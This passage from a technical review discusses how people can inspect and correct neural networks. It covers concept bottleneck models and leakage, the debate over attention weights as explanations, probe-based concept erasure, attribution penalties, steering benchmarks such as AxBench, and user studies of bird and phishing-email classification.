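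He tested the idea on CUB with only 22 named concepts. A hybrid model with 500 unnamed values identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, compared with 47.6 per cent for an independent bottleneck, and predicted the named concepts almost as well as the bottleneck did. Correcting concepts also improved the hybrid model's accuracy, but it did not help a large hybrid model trained without the extra loss. Marcou and colleagues report the same contrast for a model in which a correction can update the 500 unnamed values. Correcting concepts raised its accuracy strongly when it was trained with the loss, but left accuracy almost unchanged when it was trained without it.

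Marcou and colleagues also provide a way to check how much of the accuracy gap comes from missing concepts. They trained models on 22 bird concepts and on nine concepts for photographs of 50 kinds of animal. The last row of the table is for a linear classifier that receives the true concept values instead of a photograph.

| Model | Information beyond the named concepts | Birds | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|
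| Hard bottleneck | No | 47.9% | 68.2% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | No | 49.0% | 68.4% |
| Concept embeddings | Yes | 64.8% | 91.9% |
| Stochastic bottleneck with unnamed values | Yes | 68.2% | 91.8% |
| Ordinary network | Not restricted to concepts | 64.8% | 92.5% |
| Classifier with true concepts | No | 84.9% | 76.2% |

The leaky models were about 15 percentage points more accurate on the animals than the classifier with perfect concept values, so the concept list was too short and the extra information made up for it. On the birds, a classifier given the true values of the 22 concepts reached 84.9 per cent accuracy, more than any model achieved from the photographs. Most of the hard bottleneck's errors there therefore came from wrong concept values, and the extra information mainly compensated for the encoder's mistakes. A better encoder might have closed much of the same gap without leakage,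 if the photographs show enough to predict the species-level labels. The animal results therefore support Espinosa Zarlenga's argument better than the bird experiment he emphasises.

### Harm partway through the corrections

The extra loss trains the model for the case where a user corrects every concept, but real users will correct only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, examine what happens in between. Espinosa Zarlenga is one of the paper's authors, so it partly revises his own position. Verghese and colleagues define the harm of correcting a set of concepts S as

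harm(S) = average task loss after correcting S − average task loss before any correction

Corrections can provably do any amount of harm even if localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely. These two conditions describe what information the model stores and where, but they do not determine how the label predictor responds when a user changes the named values but not the unnamed ones.

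Suppose an encoder rates bone spurs one grade too low on blurred X-rays, and an unnamed value records the blur. The label predictor can learn to add one grade in blurred cases. If the true grade is 2, the encoder outputs 1, the predictor adds 1, and the answer is right. But if a radiologist corrects the grade to 2, the predictor still adds 1 and the answer is 3. Training on corrected concepts discourages this adjustment, but uncorrected cases still need it, and the predictor's inputs don't show whether a grade came from the encoder or a radiologist. Updating the unnamed values after a correction, as Marcou and colleagues do, could help if the model has learned how those values depend on the named ones.

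Verghese and colleagues also measured harm from corrections on CUB, using the original annotations of each photograph instead of species-level labels. They drew 80 lists of 50 concepts, trained hybrid models on each list, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average loss by 0.0198, so a user who corrected every concept accurately would have made the predictions slightly worse. After training with Espinosa Zarlenga's loss, correcting all 50 lowered the average loss by 0.0019, but in 91.2 per cent of the orders the loss still rose above its starting value at some point.

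Most of this harm was small. On average, the loss peaked only 0.0054 above its starting value. If the loss is the usual negative logarithm of the probability given to the right species, this is like that probability falling from 0.500 to 0.497. The loss on individual photographs may have changed much more, and a rise in loss does not show how many correct answers became wrong.

To reduce the harm further, Verghese and colleagues add a penalty to training for each step that makes the prediction worse:

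L_mono = average of max(0, loss after one more correction − loss before it)

With both losses, the share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4 per cent, and the highest rise fell to 0.0004. Species accuracy stayed at about 78 per cent in all three versions, but the error of the named concepts rose from 0.141 without special training to 0.156 with the first loss and 0.146 with both. Making a model easier to correct therefore made its concept values somewhat less accurate, which matters to a user who has to decide which values to correct.

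Harm was greater when the listed concepts explained less of the species label, as we would expect if leakage were the cause. But Verghese and colleagues point out that harm could also occur with a complete list, because correcting one concept and leaving a related one wrong can produce a combination that was absent from the label predictor's training data. They corrected concepts in random order, whereas a person would probably start with an obvious mistake, so the rate of harm in actual use could be higher or lower.

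### Reconstructing the reasoning

Critics of leakage also object that users can no longer work out from the displayed concept values how the model reached its answer. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that this is true of any model with an incomplete list of concepts, and that a partial explanation is still useful. His first point is mistaken, because an incomplete list can describe the bird poorly and still show how the model reached its prediction. A bottleneck with no concept for beak shape may be unable to separate two species, but its prediction still depends only on the values it displays, so a user can follow the calculation even when the answer is wrong. In the hybrid model, two birds with the same concept values can get different predictions because the model also uses 500 unnamed numbers.

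His second piece of evidence is that the hybrid model uses the named concepts in much the same way as the independent one. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two label predictors, and an average of 4.31 of the five were the same. Two independent models trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model.

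This shows that the named concepts keep their roles, but not how much they contribute to a particular prediction. If all values lie between 0 and 1, five concepts with weights of 2 can add at most 10 to a logit, while 500 unnamed values with weights of 0.1 can add up to 50. The difference in accuracy also means that the two models must disagree on at least a quarter of the birds. For many of those birds, an explanation based on the named concepts would leave out what decided the answer.

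Espinosa Zarlenga says he struggles to see a reason to choose the less accurate model. A birdwatcher who wants the right name may not have one. But someone who has to justify a decision to the person it affects may prefer a model whose reasons are all visible, or at least one that shows how much of each prediction came from the unnamed values. A hybrid with a linear label predictor could show this exactly.

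### Unfamiliar photographs and mistaken users

Corrections may also stop helping when the data change. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can then badly weaken corrections, an effect he and his colleagues named leakage poisoning in 2025. In a concept embedding model, the encoder computes both of a concept's vectors from the photograph, so the extra information remains after a correction. This helps on familiar photographs. But if the model has learned to associate tall grass with one species, the information that remains can be misleading in photographs from a region where another species lives in tall grass. Espinosa Zarlenga's defence of leakage sets this problem aside because neural networks in general, he argues, learn such shortcuts. Even if they do, his evidence that leakage can be benign applies only to data like those used in training.

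Users may also make wrong corrections, which the standard experiment excludes. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) simulated them and found that models which gain more accuracy from right corrections tend to lose more from wrong ones. When every value was wrong, the paper's own model lost more accuracy than a concept embedding model. This is expected because a larger weight on a concept such as stripes gives a birdwatcher's correction more influence on the prediction, whether the correction is right or wrong.

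A correction therefore helps only if the user judges the concept better than the encoder does, which is not a safe assumption. On CUB, the encoders of Koh and colleagues matched the species-level labels more often than the crowd workers who annotated the photographs did. Some of the workers' answers described the photograph better than the label did, but even an accurate description of an unusual bird can cause an error in a label predictor trained on species-level labels, because those labels record the usual appearance of each species.

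### Correcting a prediction and repairing the model

All these corrections apply to one input at a time. If the encoder misses stripes on birds photographed in shade, the user has to mark the stripes on every such bird. According to *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, some researchers have reduced this work by storing past corrections and applying them automatically to similar inputs. The encoder still makes the mistake, so a new kind of shaded photograph may need a new correction.

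Some faults leave the user with nothing to correct. Suppose a sparrow model includes tall grass among its concepts and predicts Savannah when this logit is positive:

ℓ = 2 × stripes + 1 × tall grass − 1.5

A bird of the other species stands in tall grass, and the encoder gives it 0.4 for stripes and 1 for grass. The logit is 0.3, so the model predicts Savannah. The value for grass is right, but the model shouldn't use it to predict the species. Setting grass to 0 would correct the prediction for this photograph, but the user would have to enter a false value, and the next bird in tall grass would have the same problem.

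*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, by Enouen and Galhotra, presents CBDebug, a method that removes unwanted concepts and then retrains the model. Verghese and colleagues cite it among work on models that use concepts differently than an expert would.

The sparrow model shows why removing a term may not be enough. Without the grass term, the logit for the misidentified bird falls to −0.7, which is correct. But the logit for a Savannah sparrow that is in tall grass and has a stripes value of 0.7 falls from 0.9 to −0.1, so the model now gets that bird wrong. The remaining weights suited a model that used grass, so they have to change. Retraining the encoder along with them could put information about grass into the stripes value. A developer can check for this by changing the background of some photographs and measuring whether the stripes value moves.

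## Changing an ordinary model through attention, probes and attributions

An ordinary network has no value named "striped chest" for a user to correct. Someone who wants to change its behaviour has to edit other values, such as its attention weights, its hidden states or the pixels of the photograph. Researchers have mostly made such edits to test whether a network uses the information an explanation identifies, and only later to give people control over the network.

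### Shuffled and replaced attention weights

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, changed the attention weights of trained networks and checked whether the predictions changed. Their main networks used a BiLSTM, an older design that reads the words of a text in order in both directions. A single attention layer then combined the BiLSTM's hidden states into one vector, from which the network computed its prediction. If a large attention weight marks the word responsible for a prediction, moving that weight to other words should change the prediction.

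Jain and Wallace found that shuffling a model's attention weights among the words often barely changed its prediction. In one negative film review, the largest weight fell on "waste", as a reader would expect. When they shuffled the weights 100 times and kept the hidden states fixed, the median change in the predicted probability was 0.006.

For each text, they also searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals while changing the prediction by no more than 0.01 (0.05 for question answering). They measured the difference by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights that don't overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In the film review, it moved the weight from "waste" to "was" and the prediction stayed the same, so a heat map of the new weights would have shown a quite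 different reason for it.

The exception was the task of recognising diabetes from hospital discharge summaries, where changing the attention weights did alter the network's predictions for patients it had identified as diabetic. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words indicate diabetes almost by themselves, so the network has no other evidence to use if its attention is moved to other words.

They also compared the attention weights with gradients, using a rank correlation where 1 means that both rank the words in the same order. The average was 0.37 on full-length film reviews and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple layer that processes each word separately, the correlations rose to about 0.65 on both. A BiLSTM's hidden state for "waste" may contain content from every other word in the review, so the attention weight on that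 state may not reflect how much "waste" itself matters. Transformers also mix content between positions, in every layer.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that nobody had shown a network that would produce Jain and Wallace's replacement weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text, bypassing the part of the network that computes them. A film review has 179 words on average, and the network reduces them to one number, so it is unsurprising that another set of weights gives the same number. Wiegreffe and Pinter also held that attention could be one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

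They first checked whether the tasks needed attention by training networks with equal attention weights on every word. On the two news tasks, this lowered the F1 score by less than 0.01, from 0.964 to 0.960 and from 0.942 to 0.934. They dropped both tasks because shuffling attention weights proves little when a network does almost as well with equal ones. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

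Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to imitate the original's predictions while using different attention weights. This was harder than choosing weights separately for each text, but it worked. On film reviews, one such network had an F1 score of 0.906, about the same as the original, while its weights had an average divergence of 0.405 from the original's. They concluded that Jain and Wallace had considerably exaggerated how easy attention is to manipulate, but not that Jain and Wallace were wrong. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) later reported that, in its experiments, the same training method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

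In a final test, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave fixed attention weights to a simpler network that processes each word without its context. The table shows the network's F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| The simple network's own training | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| The original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
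| The imitating BiLSTM | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were clearly not arbitrary, since they helped a different network on all four tasks, while the imitator's weights usually made it worse. This shows that the original weights pick out words that are informative about the answer in general, but not that the BiLSTM relied on those words. A method that always marked the informative words would pass the same test even if it had no connection to the BiLSTM.

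Wiegreffe and Pinter found the weak correlations with gradients convincing and accept that their own imitator models should make people cautious about treating attention as the one faithful account of a prediction. The two papers therefore agree more than their titles suggest. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both rest mainly on experiments and that theory has not settled the dispute. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* defends attention more strongly, arguing that the formal case against it is mistaken, at least once the ineffective part of the weights has been removed.

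### Removing the largest weights

In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) deleted attention weights and checked whether the model's answer changed. They set a weight to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. For example, deleting the largest of the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Without the rescaling, the combined vector would shrink in a way that never happened in training.

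Deleting the largest weight nearly always affected the output more than deleting a random one, which is evidence that attention weights reflect importance, but the effect was usually small. In networks that attend first to words and then to sentences, neither deletion changed the predicted class for 84 to 90 per cent of documents, depending on the dataset. Some of these cases reflect redundant evidence, since several sentences in a post about sport may each be enough to identify the topic.

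Serrano and Smith therefore kept deleting attention weights, starting with the largest, until the predicted class changed. If attention ranks the inputs well, this should take few deletions. They repeated the test with the weights ranked by gradient instead of by size. In every network with an encoder that mixes words, the gradient ranking needed fewer deletions at least 1.6 times as often as the attention ranking did. In some networks, the class changed only after most of the weights were gone, and a list of several hundred words explains little. In networks without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better, which again suggests that the mixing of words is the main source of trouble.

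These were classifiers with one or two attention layers, and Serrano and Smith warn that transformers may behave differently.

### Blocking attention between positions

In a transformer, researchers can cut the connection between two positions instead of replacing a whole set of weights. They set the attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weight exactly 0. In the earlier sparrow example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 for the chest, head and grass gave weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Blocking the chest raises the head's weight to 0.73 and the grass's to 0.27. The rest of the network runs as usual, and the researchers record how the output changes.

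In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) blocked attention between positions to follow a fact through two language models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. Given "Beats Music is owned by", the model should continue with "Apple", which it computes at the last position. Geva and colleagues stopped that position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") in a window of neighbouring layers, nine at once in GPT-2 and five in GPT-J, and moved the window through the network. They tested each model on about 1,200 prompts that it had completed correctly.

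Blocking the last position's attention to the subject ("Beats Music") in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right word by up to 60 per cent. Blocking its attention to the other words in earlier layers lowered the probability by 35 to 45 per cent. The last position thus seems to collect the relation ("is owned by") first and the subject later. A map of the attention weights might show that the last position attends to the subject in many layers, but it wouldn't show in which layers the prediction depends on that attention.

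When blocking attention has no effect, the result is harder to interpret, because the information may have reached the last position in an earlier layer or through a word in between. Any effect needs a comparison, because blocking gives the remaining positions more weight than usual, and that disturbance alone may cause some of the damage.

Two studies are designed to compare the effects of blocking different connections in a model. *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) examines how a language model chooses between options that have names and descriptions. It lists ten kinds of connection to block, so that the effect of cutting an option off from its description can be compared with the effect of cutting other connections in the same layers. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) starts with attention heads that correlate with a link between an identity and a cultural item. It then blocks the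 connection between the item and its associated identity and, as a control, the connection between the item and an identity not associated with it. If the heads carry that particular link, only the first block should weaken it.

How large the damage looks also depends on how a study reports it. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) divides the change in the log probability of the answer by its original size. A fall from −0.5 to −0.6 then counts as 20 per cent, and a fall from −2.0 to −2.1 as 5 per cent, so the same absolute change looks larger in a more confident model. The study also measures how widely attention spreads over the prompt, but notes that this can't identify which part supports the answer. Blocking attention can identify that part, but the result depends on the prompt and the layers chosen.

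### Removing whole heads

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, removed attention heads from trained transformers by replacing their outputs with zeros. In one test, they removed each of the 96 encoder heads in a translation model, one at a time. Only eight of these removals changed translation quality significantly, and four of the eight improved it. A researcher who picks one of these heads because its weights form a striking pattern has therefore probably picked one that can be removed without significantly harming the translations.

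A head may be useful even if removing it alone has little effect, because other heads may take over its work. When Michel and colleagues removed many heads together, starting with those that seemed least important, the translation model could lose about 20 per cent of its heads and the language model BERT about 40 per cent without noticeable harm. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. Some layers were much more sensitive than others. Most still worked adequately with a single head, but when only the best head was kept in the translation model's last layer of attention to the source sentence, the translation score fell by 13.56 points from 36.05.

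Head removal needs a control for the same reason as blocking. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) ranks heads by how strongly they respond to the content of a reasoning problem or to its abstract form, removes more and more of them, and compares the results with those from removing the same number of random heads. Without that comparison, a drop in accuracy might be due only to the number of heads removed.

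### Learning which weights to trust

Interventions can also make attention weights more useful for interpretation. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, begin by observing that attention heads differ. They asked a small language model for the shortest field goal in a report of an American football game. One head attended to the three field-goal distances, while two others attended to apparently unrelated parts of the text. Averaging over all the heads obscures the signal from the useful one.

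Their method gives each head a coefficient θ and scores a source sentence *s* by

score(s) = Σ θ_h × a_h(s)

where a_h(s) is the attention head *h* pays to the sentence. To find the coefficients, they delete random parts of many training prompts, measure how the probability of the model's response changes, and fit θ to predict the changes. Suppose head A gives two sentences weights of 0.6 and 0.1, and head B gives them 0.1 and 0.8. The plain average ranks the second sentence higher, 0.45 against 0.35. If the deletions show that only head A matters and θ is 2 for A and 0 for B, the scores are 1.2 and 0.2, and the first sentence wins.

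Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that the method matches approaches that delete sources separately for every prompt, with far less computation. Attention weights evidently carry information about what influences a language model, but researchers had to run experiments on the model to find out which weights do.

Changing attention has been less successful. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a constant to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks, which they thought might help a model retain context. The strongest setting increased attention to these tokens by 16 to 24 per cent, but GPT-2 and a small LLaMA model performed no better. A larger LLaMA model seemed to get worse, and the effects on a fourth model cancelled out. Inserting commas at clause boundaries did help,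 so the tokens themselves matter. Dangal and Shakya conclude that their importance lies in the content of their hidden states.

The experiment is small. Each LLaMA model had only two runs, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the increase in attention only for tokens five positions away, although they looked for benefits at 40 to 90. They also changed every head equally. Because heads differ so much, boosting a few chosen ones could give a different result. So far, though, the experiment offers little that a user could use to control a model.

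### Erasing what a probe finds

A probe can accurately detect a property that the network does not use, even when control tasks rule out memorisation by the probe. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2021) introduced a way to test whether the network uses a property by removing it from the hidden states. If the network needs the property, its performance should drop.

The researcher first trains a linear probe, whose weights, scaled to length 1, give a direction w. The next step removes the part of each hidden state that lies along it:

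h′ = h − (w · h) w

The probe now gives the same answer for every input. However, a new probe can often predict the property from other directions, so the researcher trains another, removes its direction, and repeats this until no linear probe does better than guessing the most common label. The rest of the network then runs on the edited hidden states. As a control, the researcher removes the same number of random directions, because removing enough directions will harm any network's performance.

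Elazar and colleagues applied this method to BERT, whose hidden states have 768 entries, and measured how often it still predicted the words of a sentence. Unedited, BERT was right 94 per cent of the time. A probe could tell whether a word begins a phrase with about 85 per cent accuracy, compared with 59 per cent for guessing, but erasing this property did not reduce BERT's accuracy, so BERT apparently did not use it. Erasing coarse parts of speech lowered accuracy to about 62 per cent, while removing the same number of random directions, 264, left it near 90, which shows that BERT relied on parts of speech. Erasing grammatical links between words required removing 738 directions, and removing that many at random lowered accuracy almost as much, so this test revealed little about whether BERT uses those links.

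*LEACE*, by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), replaces the repeated probes with a single formula. It rests on a proof that linear probes gain nothing from the hidden state if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every label. If striped birds average (0.6, 0.8) and plain birds average (−0.6, −0.8), for instance, an edit has to make the two averages equal. LEACE does this while changing the hidden states as little as possible on average. It removes fewer directions than there are labels, so erasing twelve parts of speech removes at most eleven directions instead of 264. A network might rebuild the property in a later layer, so Belrose and colleagues also applied the edit at every layer. For a LLaMA model with seven billion weights, the number of bits needed to encode each byte of text rose from about 0.7 to 1.7, whereas random erasure made almost no difference.

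Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that using a probe to erase a concept can remove the wrong features. They prove that a probe is likely to use other features correlated with the concept, even when the concept's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Erasing the probe's direction then damages those other features and leaves part of the concept behind. In the worst case, repeated erasure destroys everything the network needs for its task. Experiments on artificial data and text agreed with the proof.

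The two-number sparrow classifier shows both faults. Its logit is 3h₁, where h₁ represents the stripes, and it ignores h₂, which represents the white throat. Suppose a probe for the throat has learned the mixed direction (0.6, 0.8) from pictures in which the two markings usually occur together. Erasing this direction changes the hidden state of a striped, white-throated bird from (1, 1) to (0.16, −0.12). The logit drops from 3 to 0.48, which wrongly suggests that the classifier uses the throat. A striped bird without a white throat moves from (1, 0) to (0.64, −0.48), so the edited states can still be used to tell which striped birds have white throats.

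LEACE guarantees that no linear probe can find the concept in data like those used to fit it, though a more complex probe might. It also removes correlated features, because to make the averages equal it has to remove whatever in the hidden states varies with the throat, which in these pictures includes the stripes. Pictures in which throats and stripes vary independently would help more than a better formula. Even a clean erasure only removes a property and does not let the user enter the right value for one bird.

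### Attributions as a training signal

Attribution scores give even less control over a model than attention weights and hidden states, which take part in the computation and affect later steps when changed. Attribution scores are calculated separately, so overwriting a score of 0.6 for the grass behind a sparrow with 0 changes only the displayed explanation. Madsen and colleagues, in arguing for built-in interpretability, point out that attributions often measure local sensitivity, which need not match the effect of a change that means something to a person.

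A user can act on the score indirectly by editing the input, for example by painting over the grass and running the network again. This may correct that one prediction, if the painted patch doesn't cause a new error, but it doesn't stop the network from relying on grass in the next photograph.

Developers can also use attributions while training. In *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017), Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez let a person mark the parts of each training input that should not matter, and add a penalty to the loss:

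loss = task loss + λ Σ_i A_i g_i²

Here g_i is the gradient of the sum of the network's output log probabilities with respect to pixel *i*, and A_i is 1 if the person marked that pixel and 0 otherwise. Reducing the penalty during training tends to make the output less sensitive to the marked pixels. One test used handwritten digits with a grey square in a corner, whose shade revealed the digit during training but was random in the test images. An ordinary network learned to rely on the square and did badly on the test. With the penalty, it did about as well as if the squares had not been there.

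Unlike correcting a bottleneck's concept values, this changes the model for every future input. But someone has to know about the shortcut and mark it, and the penalty acts only on gradients. Suppose the effect of grass on the Savannah logit levels off beyond a moderate amount, as in the earlier function 1 − ReLU(1 − x). In photographs with a lot of grass, the gradient is 0, so the penalty is 0, although removing the grass would still lower the logit by 1. A developer should test the retrained network on photographs with the grass edited out, because a clean attribution map does not prove that the shortcut is gone.

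### A direct comparison on language models

Wu, Arora and colleagues compared many of these methods on the same concepts in *AxBench* (2025). They used two sizes of the language model Gemma 2 and two layers of each, with 500 concepts per layer. For every concept, a language model wrote some texts that contained it and some that did not. The methods that learn from examples were each given 144 of these texts per concept.

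In the detection test, each method scored new texts by whether they contained the concept. In the steering test, each method tried to make Gemma include the concept in its answers to ordinary instructions. Most methods added a direction to the hidden states to do this. Another language model marked each answer from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks, so marks of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a single 0 makes the overall score 0. A method that inserts the concept but ruins the answer therefore gets a low score.

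The table shows averages over the four layers. Detection scores are AUROC, where random guessing gives 0.5. In the prompting row, the detection score comes from asking a separate language model whether each text contained the concept, and the steering score comes from prompting Gemma itself.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| ReFT-r1, a direction trained for both tasks | 0.94 | 0.54 |
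| Difference between average hidden states with and without the concept | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | Not applicable |
| Gradient times input | 0.25 | Not applicable |

The probe was among the best methods at detecting concepts and the worst at steering. Its direction separates texts with and without the concept, but moving a hidden state along that direction produces little text about the concept. The difference between the average hidden states of the two groups of texts detected concepts as well as the probe and steered more than twice as effectively. Information that can be decoded from a hidden state is not necessarily information the model uses, so a direction chosen for its accuracy as a probe may work poorly as a control.

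The gradient methods performed worse than guessing. Wu and colleagues used them as detectors by training a classifier for each concept and scoring tokens by their contribution to its output. This is an unusual use of methods meant to explain a given prediction, so the result is fair evidence against that use but little evidence about attribution maps in general.

Sparse autoencoders were at a disadvantage because they learn their directions without labels, but the concepts came from automatic descriptions of the autoencoders' own values, which should have favoured them. Some of those descriptions may be wrong. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) later found that values that respond to a concept in the input often don't produce it in the output, and that choosing values by their effect on the output made steering two to three times better. They regard autoencoders as competitive with methods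 that learn from labels when the values are chosen this way.

In the *AxBench* steering test, prompting beat every method that edits the model, and fine-tuning for each concept came second. Prompting may be the best option for a user who just wants different text, but it gives no evidence about which internal quantities produced the answer. *AxBench* also didn't test any model trained with a concept bottleneck, such as Steerling-8B, in which the concept directions help compute every output.

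### Making an ordinary network correctable

Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024) made the most direct comparison with bottlenecks, in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*. They asked whether a user could correct the concepts of a network trained without any. Their method needs a small set of labelled examples, on which they train a probe q to read the concepts from a hidden state h. When a user supplies the right concept values c′, the method looks for a new hidden state h′ that agrees with them and is otherwise close to the old one, by minimising

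distance(h, h′) + λ L_C(q(h′), c′)

where L_C is the concept loss and λ decides how strictly the probe must agree with the user. The remaining layers then compute the prediction from h′.

If the probe is a weighted sum w · h and the new state has to match a target value t exactly, the nearest such state is

h′ = h + (t − w · h) w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Take the two-number classifier again, with a bird whose stripes it reads as −0.5 and whose logit is therefore −1.5. A probe for stripes has the weights (1, 0). Setting its value to 1 changes h₁ from −0.5 to 1 and the logit to 3. With a perfect probe for the white throat, (0, 1), the user can set the throat to any value and the logit will not move. The user can correct only what the network uses.

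Laguna and colleagues turn this into a measure they call intervenability, the average fall in the task loss when a user supplies concept values:

intervenability = average of (loss before the correction − loss after it)

A network scores about 0 if its predictions ignore the concepts, and below 0 if corrections make its predictions worse. The researchers then fine-tune the network to raise this score, so that its later layers learn to respond to corrected hidden states. For comparison, they also train concept bottleneck models and fine-tune networks in other ways, such as by teaching them to predict concepts as a side task.

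They tested the networks on artificial tabular data, photographs and chest X-rays. Fine-tuning made corrections more effective and often made the predicted probabilities more accurate. On the chest X-rays, the fine-tuned networks gained more from corrections than the bottleneck models did. The method also worked with concept labels from a model that handles images and text, so it doesn't always need people to label examples.

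The ability to correct concepts is therefore not unique to bottlenecks. However, the fine-tuned network resembles a post-hoc bottleneck in that it needs a fixed list of concepts and further training, and its explanations describe the new network rather than the original. Its later layers still receive the whole hidden state, so the concept values alone do not determine the prediction, and a user can't work out the effect of a correction from them as in a linear bottleneck. The corrections came from labels, not people, as they do in most intervention curves for bottlenecks.

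Errors in the probe also affect the edits. If the throat probe has learned the direction (0.6, 0.8), marking a throat as white will also raise the stripes value. With a more complex probe, a tiny edit may change the probe's output without changing the features that later layers use. Fine-tuning can make those layers respond to the edit, but the prediction will then depend on the probe's output, whether or not that output reflects the throat's color.

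## Studies of people using the explanations

Simulated corrections show how much a bottleneck could improve with a user who is always right, but real users can misread a concept, ignore it or trust the model when they shouldn't. Studies of people measure whether participants can predict the model's output, notice its errors and decide more accurately with its help, and how much they trust it.

A good result on one outcome doesn't guarantee a good result on another. A birdwatcher who would be right 70 per cent of the time alone can reach 80 per cent by accepting every answer from a model that is right 80 per cent of the time, without noticing any of its errors. Another birdwatcher might learn from attribution maps that the model predicts Savannah sparrow whenever there is tall grass. He can then predict its output, but he may be no better at identifying sparrows.

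### Phishing emails and sparrows

Bogani and colleagues tested whether concept bottlenecks help people make decisions. Of their 705 participants, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 identified birds as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows. Each person classified ten items without learning whether the answers were right. The researchers gave everyone eight items that the model classified correctly and two that it got wrong.

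One group had no support, and a second saw only the model's predicted label. A third also saw which of six concepts the model had detected. The fourth could switch those concepts on or off and see whether the label changed.

| Support | Accuracy on emails | Accuracy on birds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% |

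On the emails, all three supported groups did significantly better than the group without support, but they did not differ significantly from one another. On the birds, only the two groups with concepts did significantly better than the unsupported group. Neither of them differed significantly from the label-only group, with p values of 1 for fixed concepts and 0.637 for editable ones after adjustment for multiple comparisons. Anyone who copied the model would have scored 80 per cent, only two or three points below the groups with concepts.

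Concepts would be most valuable when the model is wrong. On emails the model got wrong, people with fixed concepts were right 68 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for people who saw only the label (p = 0.047). In the bird study, the averages imply that people with fixed concepts correctly identified only about half of the birds the model got wrong, compared with roughly 70 per cent for unaided participants. This difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.058), but it suggests that the concepts did little to help people avoid the model's mistakes.

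Bogani and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks help when the task is hard, the concepts are easy to identify and users interact with the model. The email concepts, such as "operational tone", were harder to judge than the bird concepts. Two of the researchers labelled the items independently and agreed on 74 per cent of the email concepts, compared with 90 per cent of the bird concepts. But the two tasks also differed in familiarity and the kind of material, so the studies can't show which of these differences mattered.

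### Participants who never edited a concept

Of the people who could edit concepts, 36 per cent in the email study and 35 per cent in the bird study never did. Participants mostly used the feature as intended. They changed 22 per cent of the wrong concept values and 9 per cent of the right ones in the email study, and 33 and 5 per cent in the bird study.

When Bogani and colleagues excluded people who never edited anything, accuracy in the group with editable bird concepts rose from 83 to 86 per cent. This was significantly higher than in the label-only group (p = 0.049), but not significantly higher than in the group with fixed concepts (p = 0.710). After the exclusion, however, the groups were no longer randomly assigned. People who edit concepts may be more careful, and careful people would probably do better with any kind of support. The label-only group presumably had careless members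 too, but the researchers could not identify and exclude them because that group had no concepts to edit.

Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this self-selection problem but doubt that it explains the whole gain, because the same exclusion brought no comparable improvement on emails. This is weak evidence, since care may matter more when people examine an unfamiliar bird than when they read an email.

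Participants identified 88 per cent of birds correctly when they edited at least one concept, compared with 79 per cent when they edited none. A gap remained among people who edited at least once during the study, so differences between editors and non-editors do not fully explain it. However, participants chose when to edit, and they may have done so for birds on which the model's mistake was easiest to see. The safest estimate of the benefit of editing compares everyone who had the option with everyone who saw fixed concepts. It shows a benefit of one percentage point on birds and none on emails.

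The bird study also excluded participants unevenly across groups. Of the 196 people excluded for failing an attention check, 130 were in the group without support and only nine were in the group with editable concepts. To fill the groups, the researchers stopped assigning people at random after the first 400. The results were the same for those 400 alone, but that does not remove the effect of the uneven exclusions. If the people who remained in the unsupported group were unusually attentive, the study may underestimate the benefit of support.

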